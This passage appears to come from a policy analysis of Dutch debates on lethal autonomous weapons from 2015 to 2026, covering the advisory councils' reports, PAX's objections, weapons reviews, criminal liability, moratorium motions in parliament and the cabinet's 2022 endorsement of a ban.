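The claim that existing law is adequate depends heavily on weapons reviews, which are legal checks on new weapons. In the Netherlands, a committee of military personnel and defence ministry officials advises the defence minister on these reviews. The councils wanted the government to apply the procedure strictly, and to urge other states to carry out reviews and share more about the results.

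PAX called weapons reviews an important instrument but thought the cabinet expected too much of them. It wrote that most states do not carry them out and even fewer are open about the results. Reviewers assess one weapon at a time and do not consider ethics. PAX also pointed out that landmines and cluster munitions had passed national reviews before states banned them.

The ministers largely conceded the facts. All 174 parties to the First Additional Protocol must review new weapons, but the government did not know exactly which of them did so. For three years it had argued at the CCW for more openness, and in April 2016 it proposed a guide to good practice, as the councils had recommended. The ministers promised that when the Netherlands bought weapons with autonomous functions in the future, they would tell parliament explicitly that the committee had reviewed them. Asked about making reviews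 international, they replied that reviews are a national responsibility.

The ministers also confirmed that the landmines and cluster munitions in question had passed review, because reviewers ask whether armed forces *can* use a weapon lawfully and no treaty banned these weapons at the time. Certain countries then often used them in ways that others considered unlawful. The ministers wrote that a simple firearm would pass too, but that the person who fires it must still obey the law. Moral views of a weapon can also change later. To limit misuse, Dutch reviewers can approve a weapon on condition that the forces follow specific rules for its use.

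This explanation is sound, but it supports PAX's point. An autonomous weapon that a navy can use lawfully on the open sea could pass a review, and a less careful state could then buy it and use it in a city, because the Dutch conditions bind only Dutch forces. The explanation also fits poorly with the ministers' next answer, where they attributed the ban on mines to the effects of the weapon itself. If that was the reason, the reviewers had missed something about the weapon, and not only about how some countries would use it.

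### Liability and *Mind the Gap*

The councils also relied on criminal law. In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic had argued that fully autonomous weapons would leave an accountability gap. They reasoned that nobody can punish a machine, and that the people behind it would usually escape liability because they had neither intended nor foreseen the unlawful attack. The councils replied that accountability shifts to the commander who deploys the weapon and possibly to the person who activates it.

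Their discussion of the possible cases is less reassuring than this conclusion. Human Rights Watch and the clinic agreed with them that a commander who uses an autonomous weapon to commit a war crime is liable. Both sides also agreed that the doctrine of command responsibility, under which commanders answer for subordinates' crimes that they should have prevented or punished, does not apply to a weapon as if it were a subordinate.

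Recklessness is a harder case. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon may well mistake a civilian radar for a military one and launches it anyway, without wanting this to happen. Under Dutch law, the commander can be liable for knowingly accepting a substantial risk of a war crime. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge, which for a consequence means that the person wants to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowing that it may occur is probably not enough. The councils wrote that most scholars and the general direction of the court's decisions exclude recklessness, and that "if this were true, there would be an accountability gap".

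The councils gave two replies to their own doubt about article 30. The International Criminal Court could still interpret the article more broadly, and every national legal system has some form of liability for accepting such a risk. But the court exists for cases in which national authorities are unwilling or unable to prosecute, so a gap in its law matters most when national law fails. The councils left the doubt out of their summary, where they stated that there was no accountability gap as long as people decided on deployment. The cabinet adopted this conclusion without mentioning the doubt.

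In the last case, people program and deploy an autonomous weapon lawfully, but a technical failure or a hacker causes a violation. The councils considered this essentially the same as a failure in any other weapon, although they expected the risk to grow as systems became more complex and more closely linked. A commander who accepts a significant risk of failure may be reckless. If the commander had no reason to expect the failure, criminal liability is hard to establish, and such cases concerned Human Rights Watch and the clinic. The state may still be responsible to another state, but the councils admitted that individual victims often struggle to bring a claim.

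D66 asked the ministers about war crimes that result from technical faults or programming errors. They answered that existing law was sufficient as long as people had meaningful control, and that extensive testing should ensure this. Testing may prevent some accidents, but the ministers did not say who would be liable for the others.

The cabinet replied briefly to *Mind the Gap* at the end of its March 2016 letter. It quoted Human Rights Watch and the clinic's definition of a fully autonomous weapon as one with a human out of the loop, or with a human on the loop whose supervision is so limited that it makes no real difference. This definition covers the Harpy. The ministers then applied the councils' definition instead, which covers a much smaller group of weapons. They repeated that control in the wider loop leaves no gap, and noted that they rejected fully autonomous weapons, as the councils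 defined them, in any case.

### The exchange in parliament

GroenLinks had asked for a moratorium before the councils began their work. In *Motie van het lid Van Ojik*, Van Ojik (2013) called on the government to follow Heyns's proposal. On 19 November 2015, a month after the councils had rejected the idea, Grashoff (2015) argued in *Motie van het lid Grashoff* that fully autonomous robot weapons threatened the right to life, and asked for a moratorium on their development, transfer, introduction and use. The ministers said they understood public concern about the technology, but did not introduce a moratorium. In March 2016 they endorsed the councils' arguments against one.

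GroenLinks members then objected that feasibility should not determine whether a moratorium is desirable. They asked whether the argument about civilian technology also applied to chemical weapons, which states have banned. Gruiters and Struyk had made the same comparison in November.

The ministers replied only to the comparison with chemical weapons. They accepted that both technologies have civilian uses but considered the two cases "totally different". They argued that chemical weapons had existed for decades and depended on fairly simple equipment and substances, mostly from the chemical and pharmaceutical industries. Lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist, many more industries used the technology, and much of it was software, which is harder to subject to export controls.

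These differences make a ban on autonomous weapons harder to verify, but not impossible to write. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers toxic chemicals according to their intended purpose, so a factory may make medicine with a chemical that is banned in weapons. States could similarly prohibit a use of software without prohibiting the software itself. Parties to the convention also accept inspections of civilian chemical plants, which casts doubt on the councils' expectation that states would refuse such intrusive checks. When the ministers said that the weapons did not yet exist, they can only have meant fully autonomous weapons in the councils' sense, because they said in the same answers that autonomous weapons did exist.

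D66 had asked directly whether the government considered a moratorium desirable. The ministers first repeated that it was unfeasible and then, "put differently", said that it was not desirable for the next five years, though they reserved the right to change their minds. They had answered a question about desirability by citing feasibility, which GroenLinks had objected to.

By then, the ministers could list twelve states that wanted additional restrictions: Algeria, Bolivia, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Ghana, Mexico, Nicaragua, Pakistan and Zimbabwe. These included four of the five states that the councils had named, but not the Holy See. The two lists are not fully comparable, because a state can want restrictions without wanting a moratorium or a ban. The twelve were still a small minority of the 121 parties to the CCW. Most of the others wanted a group of government experts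 that could discuss the weapons but not negotiate restrictions. The Dutch government shared this position and so contributed to the lack of support. The ministers feared that starting from restrictions would damage the discussion about human control.

In *Motie van het lid Grashoff*, from November 2016, Grashoff (2016) no longer asked for a moratorium. He wanted the government to seek a CCW mandate to negotiate restrictions on the production and use of autonomous weapons. Five days later, he replaced "restrictions" with the milder "control" in *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Grashoff* (2016). That December, the CCW conference set up a group of experts to discuss the weapons, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

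### The Red Cross correction

In their March 2016 letter, the ministers wrote that the International Committee of the Red Cross shared the view that a moratorium was currently unfeasible. The councils had been more careful, quoting the Red Cross's April 2015 statement that it was "not at this time" calling for a ban or a moratorium, along with its appeal to states to consider the legal and ethical issues before developing or deploying these weapons further.

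The Netherlands Red Cross told the cabinet that the International Committee of the Red Cross had made no statement about feasibility. The ministers reported this to parliament in May 2016, in their answer to D66 about the moratorium. They still pointed out, correctly, that the Red Cross was not calling for one. But it had described its thinking as still evolving, so its silence was weak evidence for the cabinet's position.

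Labour members asked about a newer Red Cross paper that set out three approaches: strengthening national procedures such as weapons reviews, defining the weapons more precisely to set limits, or working out standards for human control together with specific limits on autonomy. The ministers chose the third, alongside better weapons reviews, but described it only as a deeper interpretation of meaningful human control and left out the specific limits.

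In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states adopt new, legally binding rules. It wanted the rules to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and the use of any autonomous weapon against people. It proposed limits on the targets, duration, area and scale of use for all other autonomous weapons, so that people could exercise judgement and control over a specific attack.

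## The scientists' letter, the 2021 report and its reception

In December 2020, while the councils were working on their second report, more than 170 scientists from the Dutch artificial intelligence and robotics community asked the government to support a treaty on autonomous weapons. A year later the councils recommended an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons, and in June 2022 the cabinet adopted that recommendation. But the ban may cover far fewer weapons than the scientists wanted to ban.

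### The letter of December 2020

In their open letter, *Ondertekenaars open brief van wetenschappers over autonome wapens* (2020), the scientists noted that the government would soon review its position based on the councils' work. They wanted the Netherlands to commit to a legally binding international agreement that guarantees meaningful human control over the use of force. They also wanted it to join efforts to ban weapons that select and attack targets without such control, and to state that it would never develop, acquire or deploy them.

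The signatories gave largely the same reasons as PAX had in 2015: a lower threshold for war, rapid escalation, an arms race, unclear liability and the threat to human dignity. Eventually 177 people signed. Most worked at Dutch universities, including the professors Frank van Harmelen and Max Welling, and a few worked for companies such as Google and ING. In 2016 the ministers had argued that restrictions would harm civilian technology. The letter weakens that argument, because many of those who asked for the ban develop such technology themselves.

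PAX publicised the letter when it had more than 150 signatures and described it as the scientists' initiative. Miriam Struyk, by then PAX's director of programmes, agreed that the matter was urgent. The scientists described the weapons in almost the same words as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, but did not mention PAX. Neither they nor PAX indicated that PAX had helped to write the letter.

### PAX's case for a treaty

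In 2021, before the second report appeared, PAX set out its own proposal in *Waarom een verdrag voor autonome wapens noodzakelijk is* ("Why a treaty on autonomous weapons is necessary"). It argued that the law of war governs how states use weapons in wartime, but not how they develop, produce and spread them in peacetime. It also argued that a treaty could settle states' disagreement about how much human control the law requires. PAX again pointed to landmines and cluster munitions, which armies used for decades until states wrote specific treaties.

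PAX argued that a treaty was achievable, citing the German and Belgian coalition agreements, which both supported a ban, and ministers from Finland, Austria, Switzerland and Sweden who had called for rules. The main obstacle was the CCW's consensus rule, which had allowed Russia and the United States to delay or block progress. If the CCW failed, PAX wanted the Netherlands and like-minded states to negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states had done for landmines and cluster munitions. It expected other states to join later, and the treaty to influence even those that did not.

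PAX's view of human control had moved closer to that of the councils. It now accepted that decisions during the targeting process, or even during a weapon's design, can contribute to meaningful human control if they give people control over the effects of an attack. It wanted limits on the types of target, the area, the time a weapon stays active, and the time between a person's legal judgement and the use of force. It saw the ability to intervene after activation as only one possible safeguard. PAX's proposed treaty would therefore allow some weapons to select and attack targets on their own. It would ban all autonomous weapons that target people, and any others that people cannot meaningfully control, such as those that use machine learning to change critical settings during an operation.

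### What the councils changed

The AIV/CAVV report of 2021 departs from the first on several points that critics had raised:

| Subject | 2015 | 2021 | Earlier objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous weapons | Undesirable, but no ban needed | An explicit ban | Accepted, but the scope is unclear |
| Existing law | Adequate | Too general; states need more specific rules | Accepted |
| When people exercise control | In the wider loop | From design to deployment | Not accepted |
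| Area and duration of an attack | Left to the commander | Criteria for regulation, without figures | Partly answered |
| Moratorium | Inexpedient and unfeasible | Not appropriate at this time | Rejected again |
| Threshold for using force | Not studied enough | A possible disadvantage | Largely accepted |
| Terrorists and other armed groups | Barely discussed | A reason for both rules and investment | Accepted |
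| Liability | No gap if people decide on deployment | Possibly no individual is liable | Accepted |
| Human dignity | No serious ethical problems under human control | Ethical frameworks for decisions | Largely passed over |

The 2021 report gives some evidence of why the councils changed their approach. They wrote that they distinguished more clearly than in 2015 between fully and semi-autonomous weapons "in order to address these alarming reports", meaning warnings from members of parliament, scientists and non-governmental organisations. They also attributed to PAX the argument that the law of war is too general to provide a framework for new weapons, and repeated it in their conclusions as their own view.

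The 2021 report explained the call for a ban differently, citing the urgent need to ensure human control and the growth in military activity and investment since 2015. The Dutch scientists' letter may have influenced the report, but the open letter discussed in its chapter on the public debate was an international one from 2017. One of the Dutch signatories, Stefano Stramigioli, a professor at the University of Twente, was among the 18 named experts consulted for the report. Daan Kayser of PAX was the only one from a campaigning organisation. Most of the others came from universities, research institutes, Dutch ministries and NATO.

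### Is the Harpy fully autonomous?

The councils kept their 2015 definition of an autonomous weapon word for word. They stopped describing people as in, on or out of the loop, because these terms had not helped the international talks. Instead they distinguished between *fully autonomous weapons*, which select and attack specific targets without human involvement, and *semi-autonomous weapons*, which leave people some control.

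The councils relied on a description of semi-autonomous weapons by the ethics committee of the French defence ministry. Such a weapon can determine whether the situation meets its programmed criteria, but cannot change those criteria or start using lethal force without human intervention. The councils' examples include the Harpy and the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone with rotors.

The councils also adopted a five-level scale of autonomy devised by the roboticist Noel Sharkey and developed by Amoroso and Tamburrini, who had called the councils' 2015 approach overly permissive. At the fifth level, people set goals when they plan the mission or activate the weapon, and the weapon then selects and attacks targets based on those goals without further human involvement. The councils wrote that weapons at this level are fully autonomous and incompatible with the law of war.

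The Harpy fits that description, so it is illegal according to the scale but permissible according to the councils' list of examples. The councils did not explain the contradiction. Elsewhere they described fully autonomous weapons as systems that learn their own rules. That description would exclude the Harpy, but it would also leave a ban with few weapons to prohibit.

PAX objected to such an extreme definition in 2015 and again in its 2021 brief, because it could allow other undesirable weapons. That objection still stands if the councils' ban covers only weapons that learn their own rules, but if the ban covers the fifth level of the scale, the councils had accepted much of what PAX wanted in 2015.

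### How people should keep control

The councils kept the idea behind the wider loop and extended it to the design and purchase of a weapon. They wrote that the more autonomous a weapon is, the earlier in the decision-making process people should exercise control. PAX had already objected to such early control in 2015.

The Asser Institute, a research centre for international law in The Hague, drew up a model of this process for the councils:

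- During *development*, programmers and manufacturers write and test the software and design the weapon so that people can control it.
- During *procurement*, the state tests and certifies the weapon and carries out a weapons review.
- During *deployment*, commanders and operators exercise control, with functions that let them override the weapon, and monitor whether it still complies with the law.

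The councils added criteria that states could turn into rules. Far-reaching autonomy may be acceptable for a defensive system that stops incoming missiles, but it is less obviously acceptable for a weapon that uses lethal force against people. Such autonomy is acceptable only for a limited time and in a limited area, because conditions can change and civilians may enter the area. States should restrict it where many civilians are present. The weapon should switch itself off if it operates for longer or over a larger area than planned. Operators should be able to monitor the weapon remotely and intervene, especially when it may use lethal force.

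This partly answers PAX's 2016 question about area (streets or countries) and duration (hours or months). The councils gave no figures, but they now wanted international rules on both instead of leaving them to the commander. The criterion on intervention is a larger change. In 2016 the ministers had told D66 that people did not need to be able to intervene during an attack. The Harpy, as the councils had described it in 2015, would fail this criterion, although they now listed it as a weapon that people can control.

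The councils also asked whether a person must explicitly approve an attack on specific targets or only be able to block it, but they did not settle the question. They rejected the Red Cross's proposal to prohibit autonomous weapons from attacking people. In their view, a semi-autonomous weapon under meaningful human control may attack combatants, for example where the risk to civilians is minimal. This addresses the concern about civilians, but not PAX's objection that such attacks violate the dignity of the combatants.

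### A ban without a moratorium

In 2021 the councils relied on the practical objections to a moratorium: military and civilian technology overlap, states had not agreed on which weapons to cover, and there was too little international support. They no longer argued, as they had in the first AIV/CAVV report, that existing law made a moratorium unnecessary. They put the number of states that wanted a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons at 30, far more than the five supporters of a moratorium or ban they had named in 2015.

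These objections also apply to a ban. States would have to agree on which weapons it covers, and a permanent ban is harder to accept than a temporary suspension. The councils answered that their ban would add no new obligation. They argued that the law already prohibits fully autonomous weapons because such weapons cannot judge distinction, proportionality and precaution, and that a treaty would only make this explicit. This argument makes the ban easier to defend legally, but states that want to keep such weapons would still have to agree to it.

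The councils proposed a new protocol to the CCW, or possibly to the Geneva Conventions. It would prohibit the development and use of fully autonomous weapons and specify how people must control semi-autonomous ones. They thought the 11 guiding principles that CCW members had adopted in 2019 were too broad. They also wanted states to write the duty to review new weapons into national law, and to consider a duty to publish the results.

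On liability, the councils' position was close to that of Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic. They acknowledged that nobody may be legally liable for harm that occurs even though everyone involved did their job properly. They suggested *strict liability* for states, which would make a state responsible for damage even if it was not at fault, especially after a technical failure. This would help victims obtain compensation, but it would require a new treaty and would not make any individual criminally liable.

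Besides these rules, the councils recommended that the Netherlands spend more on artificial intelligence, robotics, quantum computing and big data, including for offensive use, and develop semi-autonomous weapons with its allies. They also wanted joint export controls and investment screening, to keep European technology from strengthening the armed forces of countries such as China and Russia. The scientists had warned that an arms race would not make anyone safer. The councils agreed that the spread of these weapons was dangerous, but concluded that the Netherlands needed semi-autonomous weapons of its own.

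### First reactions

On 7 December 2021, the day before the ministers received the second report, the defence minister told parliament in a letter that the cabinet's position was still based largely on the 2015 advice (Dutch Ministry of Defence, *Brief van de Minister van Defensie*, 2021). On 10 December, in a written answer to the Tweede Kamer, the government said it would reconsider its position and take the Red Cross's call for binding rules into account.

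Members of parliament discussed autonomous weapons on 13 December, the day the CCW's review conference opened. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een notaoverleg* (2021), the Christian Democrat member Boswijk complained that the government had asked for the advice well before the conference but received it at the last moment. The cabinet had therefore not yet responded, which made it harder for parliament to choose a course.

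The debate concerned a policy note by Salima Belhaj of D66, who wanted a separate treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons. She was relieved that the councils had reached some of the same conclusions. Van Wijngaarden of the liberal VVD considered a new treaty unnecessary and wanted the Netherlands to act with its NATO allies, not with Pakistan and Zimbabwe. He also suggested that a fully autonomous weapon might be the only defence against a hypersonic missile, because people react too slowly. The councils had used the same example to argue for semi-autonomous weapons, so he and the councils probably had similar defences in mind but classified them differently.

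Boswijk doubted that a treaty would achieve much, since the countries that make and use cluster bombs had not joined the treaty against them. Belhaj replied that states still had time to persuade others before an arms race made agreement harder. She also pointed to a weakness in the councils' distinction. The Kargu-2 may count as semi-autonomous, but the human step would be easy to remove. A state could then buy the drone within the rules and break them later with a change that outsiders may not notice.

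In an interview the same day, reported by The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, the centre's analyst Patrick Bolder, whom the councils had consulted, said that there was no clear definition of full or partial autonomy and that everything in between was under discussion. He also questioned how effective a decision in Geneva would be, because some groups that have such weapons are not represented there.

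### The cabinet's response of June 2022

Foreign minister Wopke Hoekstra and defence minister Kajsa Ollongren (2022) answered all ten recommendations in a letter to parliament. They wrote that the Netherlands had long been among the states that wanted to clarify existing law but were not yet willing to support a ban. They now adopted the councils' recommendation for a ban "in full" and mentioned a protocol to the CCW as one way to achieve it.

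The ministers then added several qualifications. The ban must not be so broad that it covers the Goalkeeper and the Patriot, or so narrow that it has no practical effect. The Dutch armed forces must remain free to research fully autonomous weapons that opponents might use. The ministers also thought it important that every state actively developing autonomous weapons join. PAX, by contrast, had argued that a strong treaty without the major powers was better than a weak one with them or no treaty at all.

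The ministers' warning against a narrow ban matches PAX's long-standing complaint, although they did not credit PAX. They proposed to separate weapons that people can use lawfully from those that they cannot, but they did not say where to draw the line, and states disagree about which weapons belong in each group. The Goalkeeper and the Patriot are easy cases, because they fall outside even the councils' 2015 definition of an autonomous weapon. The Harpy would have been a better test, but the ministers did not mention it.

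Hoekstra and Ollongren called the councils' criteria for human control "a good basis for regulation". They declined to endorse a specific definition of meaningful human control, because the control needed against a missile over the open sea differs from that needed in a crowded city. They said they aimed to preserve "human judgment" in the use of autonomous weapons. The criteria could help put this into practice, but the ministers did not say whether a person must make that judgment for each attack.

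The ministers accepted only part of the advice on weapons reviews. They said states should be as open as possible, but opposed a duty to publish everything, for reasons of security and commercial confidentiality. They also wanted each state to decide whether to put the review into national law. They promised to explore strict liability and to ask for another update of the report "at a future milestone". Their letter did not include the declaration the scientists had asked for, that the Netherlands would never develop, acquire or deploy weapons without meaningful human control.

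### The talks since 2022

By March 2026, PAX was calling for a treaty that prohibits fully autonomous weapons and regulates the others. The councils had recommended the same combination in 2021, but PAX and the councils still classified weapons differently. PAX's main example of a worrying autonomous weapon was the Kargu. According to a UN report, forces in Libya had programmed it to attack without a data connection to its operator. The councils had listed the Kargu-2 as a semi-autonomous weapon, a type they would allow states to use if people keep meaningful control.

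PAX also blamed a small minority of states for obstructing the CCW and looked increasingly to other forums. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution that set up informal consultations on autonomous weapons, which PAX hoped would press states to agree on a treaty. In 2022 the Dutch cabinet had preferred to continue within the CCW because the main military powers take part in it.
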